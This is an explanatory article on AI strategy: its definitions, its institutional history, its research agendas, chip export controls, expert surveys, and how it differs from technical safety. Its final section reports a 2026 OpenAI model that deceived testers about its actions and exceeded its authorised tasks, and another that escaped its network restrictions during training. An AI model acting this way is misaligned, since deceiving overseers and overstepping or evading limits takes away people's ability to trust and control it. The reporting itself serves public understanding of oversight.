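# AI strategy: the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI

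## What AI strategy is and where the field came from

AI strategy is the study of what humanity should aim for as artificial intelligence becomes powerful enough to change how people work, who owns what, who governs, and how states deal with one another. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's vocabulary, lists a now-standard definition of the field as research into "how humanity can best navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI systems". The definition covers politics, economics, military affairs, governance and ethics. Typical questions are whether the world would be better off with the most capable AI in a few hands or in many, and which research problems deserve money and people first.

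Outside the field, "AI strategy" usually means a plan based on one actor's interests. A bank might plan to use AI to cut costs or win customers, and a government might plan to build up its own AI industry, talent and armed forces. Researchers in the field are concerned with the outcome for everyone, and they study corporate and national plans because those plans will affect that outcome. For example, Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, describes *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an analysis of China's national AI strategy that Oxford researchers published as part of an effort to understand one of the most important actors.

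Some terms come up often in this literature. Compute means the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. Alignment means that an AI system reliably does what its designers want, even when it is very capable. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all important cognitive tasks. "Advanced AI" is a looser term. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, whose research agenda did much to shape the field, used it in 2018 for systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those that existed then. By that measure the leading models of 2026 already count as advanced, so part of the transition to advanced AI is under way.

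The agenda in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) describes how AI could change employment, wealth, power and world order. AI could alter who can find work and how secure their jobs are. It could make societies much wealthier while widening the gap between rich and poor, both within and between countries. It could give governments new tools to watch and repress their citizens, but it could also help citizens hold governments to account. It could also shift military and economic strength between states, perhaps abruptly enough to set off a race or break up the open trading system of recent decades.

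These effects influence one another, which is part of the reason for studying them in one field. Dafoe describes one such link in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018). An AI company with many customers collects more data, which it uses to improve its product and attract more customers. Serving each extra customer costs it almost nothing. A few firms may therefore keep their markets for a long time. Countries without such a firm then have a motive to protect and subsidise one of their own, so the ownership of wealth also becomes an issue in trade between states.

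### How large a change counts as transformative

The standard definition singles out "transformative AI" for special attention, but writers in the field differ considerably on how large an effect AI must have to qualify. Holden Karnofsky set a very high bar in 2016, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. He counted AI as transformative if it brought about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The first turned hunter-gatherers into settled civilisations, and the second began the self-sustaining economic growth of the past two centuries.

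Dafoe chose a lower threshold, defining transformative AI as advanced AI "that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A radical change in any one of the three is enough. One example comes from Dafoe's interview. Nuclear states rely on missile submarines and mobile launchers to survive a first strike and retaliate. If software could find most of those weapons by analysing satellite images and undersea sensor readings, the balance of power would change radically, even if work in factories, farms and offices stayed the same. Such a system would meet Dafoe's threshold but fall far short of Karnofsky's.

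Dafoe's reasons are partly practical. Most research on the effects of AI does not concern changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, so a field limited to changes that large would cut itself off from that research. He also worried that it would overlook large changes that start small. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people who saw them. About ten years passed between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the demonstration that persuaded a major funder to take it seriously. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers built their first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. Dafoe concedes that, under the wider definition, researchers may spread their effort over middling effects and lose sight of the largest.

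Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out another weakness in it, which is that nobody has said what makes a change "radical". They find Karnofsky's version more specific but still unclear about what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. Their own account first requires that a transformative technology be able to cause practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity meets this condition, because removing it now would disrupt hospitals and trade and would very probably kill people on a large scale. Changes that are practically irreversible still differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and in extremity (how large they are for their time).

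From these dimensions Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone build three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A pervasive rise in productivity would be a key sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI could also bend the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

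The top level is close to Karnofsky's threshold. Dafoe's definition covers all three levels, because his examples range from finding submarines to superintelligence.

The level researchers choose determines what they study. Those who use Karnofsky's threshold will focus on AI that can do most economically relevant work or automate much of science, and will have little reason to study face recognition. A lower threshold would also include mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI of their day could produce irreversible effects in both areas without further technical advances. The choice of level also affects forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. A forecaster could consistently answer "already" for the narrow level and "decades from now" for the radical one, and two forecasters who use the same word for different levels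 will seem to disagree when they don't.

Preparation also depends on whether AI moves through the levels in order. If it does, each stage gives warning of the next and institutions have time to adapt. But AI might stop at one level or skip others. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead, at least directly, to any broader transformation. A sudden technical advance could in principle bring radical change with no milder stage before it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open which pattern AI will follow and call the question underexplored.

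All of these definitions are hard for lawmakers to use because they identify a technology by its effects on society. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that people may be able to judge those effects only in retrospect, after the systems have spread through the economy. One definition in that review tries to set a measurable threshold by counting only software that would increase the world economy's growth rate tenfold if everyone used it wherever it was profitable. That is clearer, but it leaves out the submarine case and every other change that doesn't work through economic growth. Dafoe's threshold suits AI strategy better because the field is about political power as much as economic output, and writers can use the three levels when a particular claim needs more precision.

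### From *Superintelligence* to the governance agenda

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It was initially meant to run for three years and, according to the *FHI Final Report*, brought together researchers from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and other disciplines. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became the field's founding text. It is largely about the danger of machines that far surpass human intelligence, but several chapters deal with questions that people in the field would now call strategic. Dafoe recommends four of these chapters to newcomers. They cover the speed of an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research), decisive strategic advantage (a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals), worlds in which several powers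 compete, and what Bostrom calls the strategic picture.

An institution followed within a year, a joint centre proposed by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge to develop policies for governments and companies to adopt before very powerful AI existed. Their proposal, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, uses nuclear fission as a cautionary example because policy often came after the technology, and catastrophic risks resulted. Safety strategies might take decades to implement, so work on them had to begin well before anyone could build a broadly superhuman machine.

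The money came through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, with funds from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015) lists a recommended award of $1.5 million for the centre, with Bostrom as primary investigator. It was the largest grant in a round that drew nearly 300 applicants and gave out nearly $7 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*. In December 2015 Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a separate institute with a broader remit that planned to collaborate with the new strategic centre, according to *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Whittlestone later worked at the Leverhulme Centre.

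The Strategic AI Research Center grew into Oxford's Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom and Dafoe directed together. Dafoe had previously studied the causes of war, including the role of reputation and honour. By May 2018 he counted almost a dozen people in the group. He told Wiblin that interest in AI strategy had grown for the same reasons as interest in AI safety, including Bostrom's book and AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go, but had lagged it by about two years. He guessed that this was because AI researchers, who worked closest to the problem, saw it before social scientists and policymakers did.

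Dafoe had been drafting a research agenda since July 2017, and version 1.0 is dated 27 August 2018. It describes "AI governance" as a field that "studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", with the same political, economic, military and ethical scope as before. This is almost word for word the definition of AI strategy.

He does not seem to have seen this as a break. In the May interview he said that the community had historically called the subject "AI strategy", and that one could also say "AI governance" or "AI politics". He didn't argue for any of these names. In the same conversation he used "AI governance" more narrowly, for the one of three research branches that studies what institutions people would build if they could cooperate. In the agenda that branch became "AI ideal governance", so "AI governance" could refer to the whole field.

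The reasons "governance" became the more common name have to be inferred. The agenda's abstract presents the central problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions, and "governance" is the ordinary word for that. "Strategy" was also ambiguous. The Oxford group itself had a line of work on "Chinese AI strategy", where the word meant a national plan, which is the sense outsiders would expect. The old name did not disappear, however. *Select Recorded Talks*, a list of Dafoe's lectures, includes a 2019 talk titled "AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance".

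The two terms have since diverged somewhat in meaning. AI governance is the broader term, covering the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. AI strategy is research into which high-level goals would most improve the outcome of the transition. For example, how to design a licensing scheme for frontier developers is a governance question. Whether the scheme is worth having depends partly on a strategic question, which is whether the world would benefit if those developers slowed down. Writers don't use the terms consistently, and "AI governance" in a text from around 2018 may have either meaning.

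### Who does the work in 2026

The Future of Humanity Institute has closed, as has the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions. Dafoe moved into industry. 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable* gives his position as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

Small organisations now do much of the work that Bostrom's institute once did, and often call it "macrostrategy". The fullest guide to them is *Macrostrategy research*, an undated page by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that cites work from December 2025. It describes macrostrategy as a loosely connected set of efforts to find neglected issues, rank the known ones and work out what kind of future is worth aiming for. Macrostrategy is broader than AI strategy, and includes questions about the moral status of digital minds, the division of resources in space, and whether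 AI deserves so much attention compared with other problems. But 80,000 Hours says it is increasingly difficult to do serious macrostrategy work without giving AI some attention.

80,000 Hours gives Forethought, a research group that studies how to cope with very rapid AI progress, as its clearest example of an organisation devoted to AI macrostrategy. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, of how the most capable systems might develop. Researchers at ACS Research study "gradual disempowerment", another risk that they consider neglected. Other organisations do strategic work alongside a different main task. Redwood Research mostly develops ways to control and align AI systems, but some of its staff also write about which plans would make sense at different levels of political will. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy do strategic research to guide their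 grants. Rethink Priorities uses the older label for the "AI strategy team" it has set up, though the team had published nothing when 80,000 Hours compiled its list.

80,000 Hours guesses that "probably only dozens" of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. This count uses a narrow definition that excludes more practical work on AI governance, which the organization treats as a separate profession with closer ties to policymakers. Many people who fit the definition do not call their work "macrostrategy", and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there is no agreed term for it.

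## What the field studies and how its findings reach decisions

Dafoe's 2018 agenda sorts the field's questions into three clusters, which he explains by comparing the work to building a new city. The technical landscape corresponds to what the builders must know about their materials, including what they can do, what they cost, and how the price and strength of steel are changing. AI politics corresponds to the conflicts among developers, residents and businesses, who want different things from the city and may harm one another in pursuing them. For AI, the parties are firms, governments, researchers and publics. Ideal governance corresponds to the infrastructure, laws and master plans that would make the best city. The comparison makes AI strategy look easier than it is, because most cities have an authority that can adopt a master plan and no such authority exists for AI worldwide.

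### The three clusters and the decisions they affect

A central technical question is whether new capabilities will arrive gradually, one after another, or rapidly across the board. Dafoe lists several ways a sudden advance could happen, one of which depends on inputs that are useful only in combination. He illustrates it by writing progress as f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), where the letters could stand for computing power, data and algorithmic insight. The scarcest input then sets the level of progress. If Y and Z are at 1 but X is at 0, progress is 0, and raising X to 1 raises progress to 1. Years of investment in Y and Z might therefore show little result until X improves.

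Whether AI progress is discontinuous or gradual would change whom a government or funder tries to influence. Sam Clarke argues in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022) that discontinuous progress would probably leave only a few actors making the high-stakes decisions, and that most of the value of governance would come from influencing them. Gradual progress would leave more time to write and correct rules for a whole industry.

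Dafoe also asks how far outsiders will be able to observe whether an AI system is safe. If inspectors could check a system from outside, states could sign an international agreement without opening their laboratories to rivals. Otherwise, negotiators would have to ask for much more intrusive access or base the agreement on something easier to see, such as the chips that developers use.

In AI politics, Dafoe asks how much it matters to the world whether the leading developer is far ahead. A large lead might give that developer time to work on safety without fear of being overtaken, but it might also let the developer dominate everyone else. A government needs some view on this when deciding whether to use subsidies or export controls to widen its own companies' lead. Dafoe also asks how countries will respond to large rises in unemployment and inequality, and whether their responses will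 help or hinder global cooperation on AI. If mass unemployment would make governments less willing to cooperate, diplomats would have reason to accept a weaker agreement now rather than wait for a stronger one.

The questions in ideal governance are more philosophical, though they also affect practical choices. Dafoe asks what values humanity would want its institutions to pursue, or would want if people understood themselves and the world better. If people's values are likely to change on reflection, the drafters of a founding charter should make it easy to amend. He also asks what mechanisms could assure powerful actors that a proposed regime would suit them. The answer would shape what a treaty offers the leading states, such as a veto or a guaranteed share of the economic gains. Dafoe thinks this work should start early because the stakes are still relatively low, and because powerful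 actors may cooperate sooner if they see a long-term plan compatible with their interests.

In the literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Matthijs Maas divides the field by how close the work is to action, separating research that clarifies the problem, research that identifies options and work that prescribes policy. He finds that most of the field's work has gone into clarifying the problem, and that the literature on this is better organised than the literature on concrete proposals. He estimates that his review captures at best about 70% of the relevant research, partly because much of it is unpublished.

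### From a research question to a rule in force

Clarke describes a chain that runs from foundational research to applied policy work. Each stage uses what the previous one produced:

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy research | A broad aim (good long-term outcomes from advanced AI) and open questions about how AI will develop | High-level goals that would clearly improve the odds of achieving the aim |
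| Tactics research | High-level goals | Plans for reaching them |
| Policy development | Plans | Recommendations ready for policymakers, with a precise request and suitable wording |
| Advocacy | Recommendations | A decision by a government or company to adopt them |
| Implementation | An adopted policy | Working rules and practices, run by civil servants or company staff |

Strategy research can be narrow. A researcher might estimate how much computing power the human brain uses, because the figure informs estimates of when transformative AI could arrive, and that timing affects which goals make sense. If transformative AI is coming soon, slowly training a large field of experts is a less promising goal. Tactics research starts from such a goal. For example, Clarke cites a plan for AI developers to make claims about their own work easier to verify, with the goals of improving oversight and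 reducing pressure to cut corners.

Advocates also learn what policymakers care about and who has authority over a policy, and the people drafting proposals revise them accordingly. Researchers who ignore political feasibility may produce plans that nobody can use. Clarke calls the scheme a simplification, and one commenter doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation. Export controls on advanced chips are the best candidate for one that has.

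### The chip supply chain as a test case

Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips. If only a few companies can make those chips, governments with power over these companies may be able to influence who trains such models and on what terms. The strategic question is whether supply is concentrated enough for this to work.

Even if chip supply is concentrated, Dafoe's formula implies that restricting chips slows a developer only while chips, rather than talent or data, are its scarcest input. Dafoe also asks how quickly actors can buy the inputs to AI and how easily a latecomer can leapfrog the leaders. A country that could build its own chip industry in a few years would escape the restriction and might end up less dependent on other countries.

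The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, mapped the semiconductor supply chain in detail. CSET works mostly on the later stages of the path from research to decisions, but Clarke counts this mapping as strategy research. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, lists it in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) among the research since 2015 that he found especially informative. He also says the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML are among the firms that might make some of the most important decisions about AI, and describes the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as leaders in key parts of the supply chain.

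Research of this kind can identify a policy tool without showing what to use it for. A government could restrict chips to slow a rival, track them to find out who is training large models, or make access to them conditional on a safety agreement. Each goal calls for a different plan. A government that wants to slow a rival faces tactical questions, such as whether to restrict finished chips, the machines that make them, or both. Restricting the machines does more to stop the rival from building its own chip industry, but the United States cannot make this work if Dutch and Japanese companies are free to sell theirs.

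Policy development depends heavily on detail. Clarke warned that a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless, and a loophole later appeared in US export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and some of the equipment for making them. For chips, it set thresholds for processing power and for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers a version of one of its chips with a slower connection, which the rule did not cover. The department rewrote the thresholds a year later.

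The research's contribution to the adoption of these controls is harder to establish. The clearest evidence concerns its influence within the field. Muehlhauser's praise shows that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI governance work, found the mapping useful, though it also funded CSET. AI Safety Fundamentals, a training programme, goes further in a careers guide. It lists CSET's work among the field's significant successes because the work "arguably established" chip chokepoints as a promising way to reduce AI risks. But it presents the list as a guess, and neither source shows that an official relied on the research when writing the rules.

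The evidence that CSET's research influenced the 2022 export controls is circumstantial. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021. His move gave CSET's ideas a route into government, but it does not show that the controls would have been different without them. Officials also appear to have known about this kind of restriction before CSET published its two main reports on the supply chain in January 2021. In May 2020, the Commerce Department had restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment. The department justified the 2022 controls mainly by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, long-standing American concerns that do not depend on any theory about transformative AI. The research probably made the controls easier to design and defend, but stronger claims would need evidence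 such as internal documents or testimony from the officials who drafted the controls.

Implementation has also been less stable than the table might suggest. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended chip controls to most of the world and tied larger exports to security conditions. This came closer to governing AI development than a restriction aimed mainly at China would. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip the controls had kept out of China, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Since a president can change licensing policy this quickly, the December 2025 terms may no longer apply in late 2026.

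In this case, concentrated supply gave one government the means to restrict access to AI chips, at least for a time. Whether the restrictions made the transition to advanced AI safer depends on whether the world benefits when one country's developers keep a large lead, which is one of Dafoe's unanswered questions.

### Where the chain breaks

Muehlhauser thinks the chain is weakest at its first stage. From about 2015, Open Philanthropy struggled to find enough worthwhile AI governance grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted, which he attributes to three bottlenecks.

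The first is a shortage of people. Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a major moral priority, motivated Muehlhauser's grantmaking. He estimated that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and far fewer had the skills for AI governance. He compared this with about 3.3 million vegetarians in the United States.

A funder could get around this shortage by paying other people to pursue useful goals for their own reasons, but it would have to know which goals are useful. Muehlhauser calls this knowledge strategic clarity, and the lack of it is his second bottleneck. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, he reported very little consensus on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential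 catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more experienced people.

More research might help, but the third bottleneck is that such research is hard to delegate. People who aren't thinking about the very long term usually approach a question differently, and it is difficult to define a project that will still produce the answer a longtermist funder needs. The field therefore values disentanglement research, which turns a tangled question into separate ones that can be studied. The bottlenecks reinforce one another, because without clear goals the funder can't make good use of outsiders, and the work of clarifying those goals falls back on people who are already in short supply.

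Muehlhauser thought some work was worth doing already. Open Philanthropy funded a few goals that it thought clearly worthwhile, such as certain kinds of alignment research and greater awareness of how hard it is to guarantee that complex AI systems are safe and secure. He advised individuals to build skills and credibility for a later "AI crunch time", when the most important decisions would be made. Clarke similarly thought that, given the uncertainty, most policy work should build general capacity, such as government monitoring of AI development, alongside specific proposals that are obviously good, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command systems.

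Muehlhauser's standard is demanding, however. He wanted to know which goals would improve the long-run outcome by enough to beat other uses of the money. Governments rarely know this much before they act, and the United States restricted chip exports without waiting for researchers to agree on what a good transition would look like. Policymakers who lack strategic clarity may still adopt measures for other reasons, with nobody able to say with much confidence whether the measures help.

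### Whether agreement has grown

Max Räuker and Michael Aird tried to measure these disagreements systematically in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), which Open Philanthropy commissioned from Rethink Priorities. They contacted 229 people they believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance and received 107 responses (47%) in October and November 2022.

Räuker and Aird mainly asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. They defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention, and gave "improve literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa" as an example from another field. They also asked respondents to suggest further goals, to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive, and to describe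 their "theory of victory", a high-level plan for managing the technology so that the good results last.

The public post does not include the spread of answers. Rethink Priorities kept the results in a separate folder with a policy on how readers may share them. At first readers had to request access, but in July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the balance of risks and benefits. The sharing policy, which stayed in place, may have been sensible, but it makes the results harder to use in public debate. The results have also aged. In a later comment, the survey team said that the survey predated ChatGPT and other events that had greatly changed what AI governance work needed to cover, and that a follow-up was possible.

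Later surveys found broad support for particular safety measures. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society whether they agreed with 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to reason across many domains. The practices included testing models for dangerous capabilities and letting third parties audit them. All but one had majority support. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. The experts considered many of them effective and technically feasible, especially independent audits, risk assessments before a model's release and sharing reports of safety incidents.

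This is progress for policy development because regulators can see which requirements are likely to have expert support. It doesn't settle Muehlhauser's problem, because people can agree that companies should audit their models while disagreeing about whether those companies should speed up or slow down. A respondent can also endorse 50 practices at once, but a funder or government has to choose where to spend its money and political capital.

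In *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* (2022), Maas distinguishes between strategic clarity, strategic consensus (almost everyone shares the same plan) and strategic coherence (different groups' actions do not seriously undermine one another). He thought that research had not yet produced much more consensus, but suggested that several well-developed plans might serve the field as well as a single one if they were coherent. Coherence is hard to achieve. For example, a group that wants to preserve an American lead may support chip controls that make it harder for another group to build cooperation with China.

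The most recent evidence comes from *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), which surveyed 59 attendees of a summit on existential security. Of these, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents were divided over the risk of AI systems seizing power themselves. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on that risk, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%.

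Respondents also chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest. Because these belong mostly to the later stages of Clarke's chain, many respondents seem willing to push for decisions while the strategic disagreements continue. In memos for the summit, attendees still disagreed about how well alignment was going and whether using AI to do alignment research was a workable plan.

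Even the agreement on human seizures of power may partly reflect who attended the summit. One critic said that the organisers had invited people from a cluster representing perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk, and that the recommended reading had promoted this concern. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the material, but accepted that the effect was real. The summit survey also differed from Räuker and Aird's in both its questions and its respondents, so the two cannot show a trend. There is good evidence of growing agreement on specific safety practices, but only weak evidence of it on the high-level goals that Muehlhauser was asking about.

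## How AI strategy differs from technical AI safety

Part of the disagreement about high-level goals is about how hard it will be to make very capable AI systems behave as their designers intend. Technical AI safety is the study of this problem, and it is the field that outsiders most often confuse with AI strategy. Dafoe distinguishes safety research, which deals with how people build AI, from governance research (his 2018 name for what others called AI strategy), which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it.

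Both fields aim to make AI benefit humanity. A technical safety researcher might look for ways to make a system accept correction from a human overseer, or to work out what a trained network has learned. An AI strategy researcher asks whether the people in charge of the system have the incentives, time, training and organisational support to use such methods well.

One of Dafoe's examples of a safety problem is a boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect reward. Its designers needed a better way to specify what they wanted, which no change in the law would have given them. He also describes risks that could arise even if every AI system worked as intended and nobody misused one. For example, AI could raise the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war by changing the military balance faster than states can develop the understandings and institutions to cope with it.

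In a footnote, Dafoe says that all the work needed for beneficial AI can be classed as either safety or governance, with no overlap. This claim is easier to defend for some kinds of work than for others.

### What would remain if AI obeyed its owners

AI strategy is more than a branch of safety research, because it would still have problems to study even if safety researchers found a cheap method for making any AI system, however capable, reliably do what its owner wants. Dafoe names four sources of catastrophe from advanced AI, and such a method would remove only one of them.

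One danger is that broadly superhuman systems that are not fully aligned with human values could lead to an existential catastrophe. A technical method for aligning them would remove this danger only if everyone used it. Dafoe thinks the risk is probably much greater when companies and countries are racing, because safety measures are likely to take time and money, and a developer in a hurry may skip them.

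Advanced AI could make what Dafoe calls robust totalitarianism, tyranny that AI helps to entrench, more likely. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some refuse. Dafoe points out that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of military officers, historically one check on leaders. Unreliable weapons might accidentally preserve some of this check, because a ruler could not be sure whom they would attack. Reliable weapons would remove it, and could also help a small group take power in a democracy.

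Alignment would have mixed effects on the risk of war between great powers. It would prevent some accidents, such as a warning system falsely reporting an attack. But a state could still start a war because it expects to be weaker later. If a rival is about to acquire AI that makes a successful first strike possible, knowing that the AI will obey the rival's generals won't reassure the state, and may even give it more reason to attack now. Two sets of military systems, each following its orders exactly, could still escalate a crisis before human commanders understood what was happening.

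The remaining source is what Dafoe calls value erosion from competition, in which each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately cares about and what it must do to keep its wealth and power. For example, a newspaper's owners may value careful human reporting while its competitors publish machine-written stories at a hundredth of the cost. An aligned AI system would give the owners what they ask for, but competition may lead them to ask for cheaper stories. Reliable systems could speed up this erosion, because owners would feel safe handing over more of the work.

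Alignment could help with some of these problems too. Dafoe suggests that AI might make negotiations more efficient and let states check compliance with an agreement while protecting privacy. Negotiators would have more reason to trust such tools if they knew the tools worked as intended, though the states would still have to want an agreement.

The result of this test also depends on whose wishes count. If "aligned" meant aligned with the interests of humanity, a dictator's AI would refuse to help him, and totalitarianism would be less of a threat. But someone would then have to decide what those interests are and make every developer build to that standard. Neither task is a machine learning problem, so AI strategy would still be distinct from technical safety under this definition.

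### How the cost of safety connects the two fields

Researchers in the two fields study different questions, but they need each other's results. Dafoe uses the term "safety production function" for the relation between what developers put into safety and how much safety they get. The inputs include money, computing power, talent and time for evaluation. Developers can also gain safety by giving up capability, for example by making a system slower, less general or less able to act on the world.

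Dafoe distinguishes views about the difficulty of safety by how much more money, time or other relevant resource a system needs to be safe. The last column below applies his percentages to a project that would take two years without the safety work.

| View | Added cost | Extra time on a two-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% | About one to ten weeks |
| Medium | 10–100% | About ten weeks to two years |
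| Hard or near impossible | More than 100% | More than two years |

Suppose the leading developer in a two-year project is six months ahead of a rival that plans to skip the safety work. The leader can do that work and still finish first if it adds less than 25% to the project. If it adds more, the leader loses its place unless the rival does the same work or agrees to wait. This example simplifies the races that researchers have modelled mathematically, but it shows why a technical estimate of how hard safety is matters to diplomats. One careful leader may be enough if safety is easy, but if it is hard, rivals have to cooperate, and each has to give up a great deal.

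Dafoe adds that much depends on how strongly profits and power respond to performance, especially relative to rivals. A developer can give up some capability if its slightly weaker product still sells, but the same loss could be ruinous if every customer or general wants the best system available. He expects the problem to be manageable without radical new institutions when safety reduces performance only slightly and small differences in performance matter little.

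Institutions, in turn, affect whether developers use safety methods that already exist. Dafoe mentions Volkswagen, which deceived regulators about its cars' emissions. The company had working pollution controls, but its software ran them fully only during official tests, so better engineering alone would not have solved the problem.

For the same reason, people who agree that safety falls in the medium range can still expect very different outcomes. Dafoe describes several views. Some people expect companies to pay for safety because, like bridge builders, they don't want their products to fail. Others think this will happen only after a few accidents have led to lawsuits, consumer pressure or regulation. That view assumes the first accidents will be ones the world can recover from. Still others expect humanity to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Pessimists expect overconfidence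 and the pursuit of profit and power to make developers too impatient. Some of them think the problem would be almost impossible to solve unless developers had about two years to work on a finished system, in which case it would be manageable.

If those pessimists are right, an agreement that gained two years could be as valuable as a research breakthrough. Technical work can also make agreements easier to reach. A method that halves the time needed for safety reduces what each rival has to give up. Dafoe asks whether developers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities, which might let outsiders check the objectives without learning how the developer made the system so capable.

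Dafoe goes further and says that building the right institutions is plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four sources of catastrophe. Whether they are sufficient depends on how hard safety is (see the table above). If it is hard or near impossible, institutions will be enough only if they can stop everyone from building the dangerous systems for as long as the research takes.

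### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that it had intended to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. OpenAI had designed the model to handle complex tasks with less human help. The company's internal tests produced several technical findings:

- The model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.
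- It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it would rely on external tools when this was unsafe.
- It was better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete.
- The cause of the regression was still unclear. OpenAI planned to investigate it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

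The improvement and the failures may be connected, because an agent that has learned to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Dafoe's agenda describes this trade-off between safety and performance, which here occurs within a single product.

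The findings also depend on the choice of test, even among tests of whether a model stays within authorised limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the previous Astra model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation.

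OpenAI could not learn from the results how much deception or overreach was too much, or who should decide. It set the standard itself and judged that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said that the bar is particularly high for models released to users, which leaves open what standard should apply to models that only OpenAI's staff use. Models can cause trouble before release, as on 20 September, when a different OpenAI model, still in training, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

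Another strategic question is who should learn about such results. The public heard about the decision through a *Wall Street Journal* report that quoted Jain. The accounts by Rai, Mint and Digital Trends describe the failures but give no failure rates. For the previous model, which OpenAI did release, the company published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a detailed test report with sections on outside evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research. Other developers training similar agents might learn more from a failed model than from a successful one, but details of how a model evades its limits could help people who want to misuse it.

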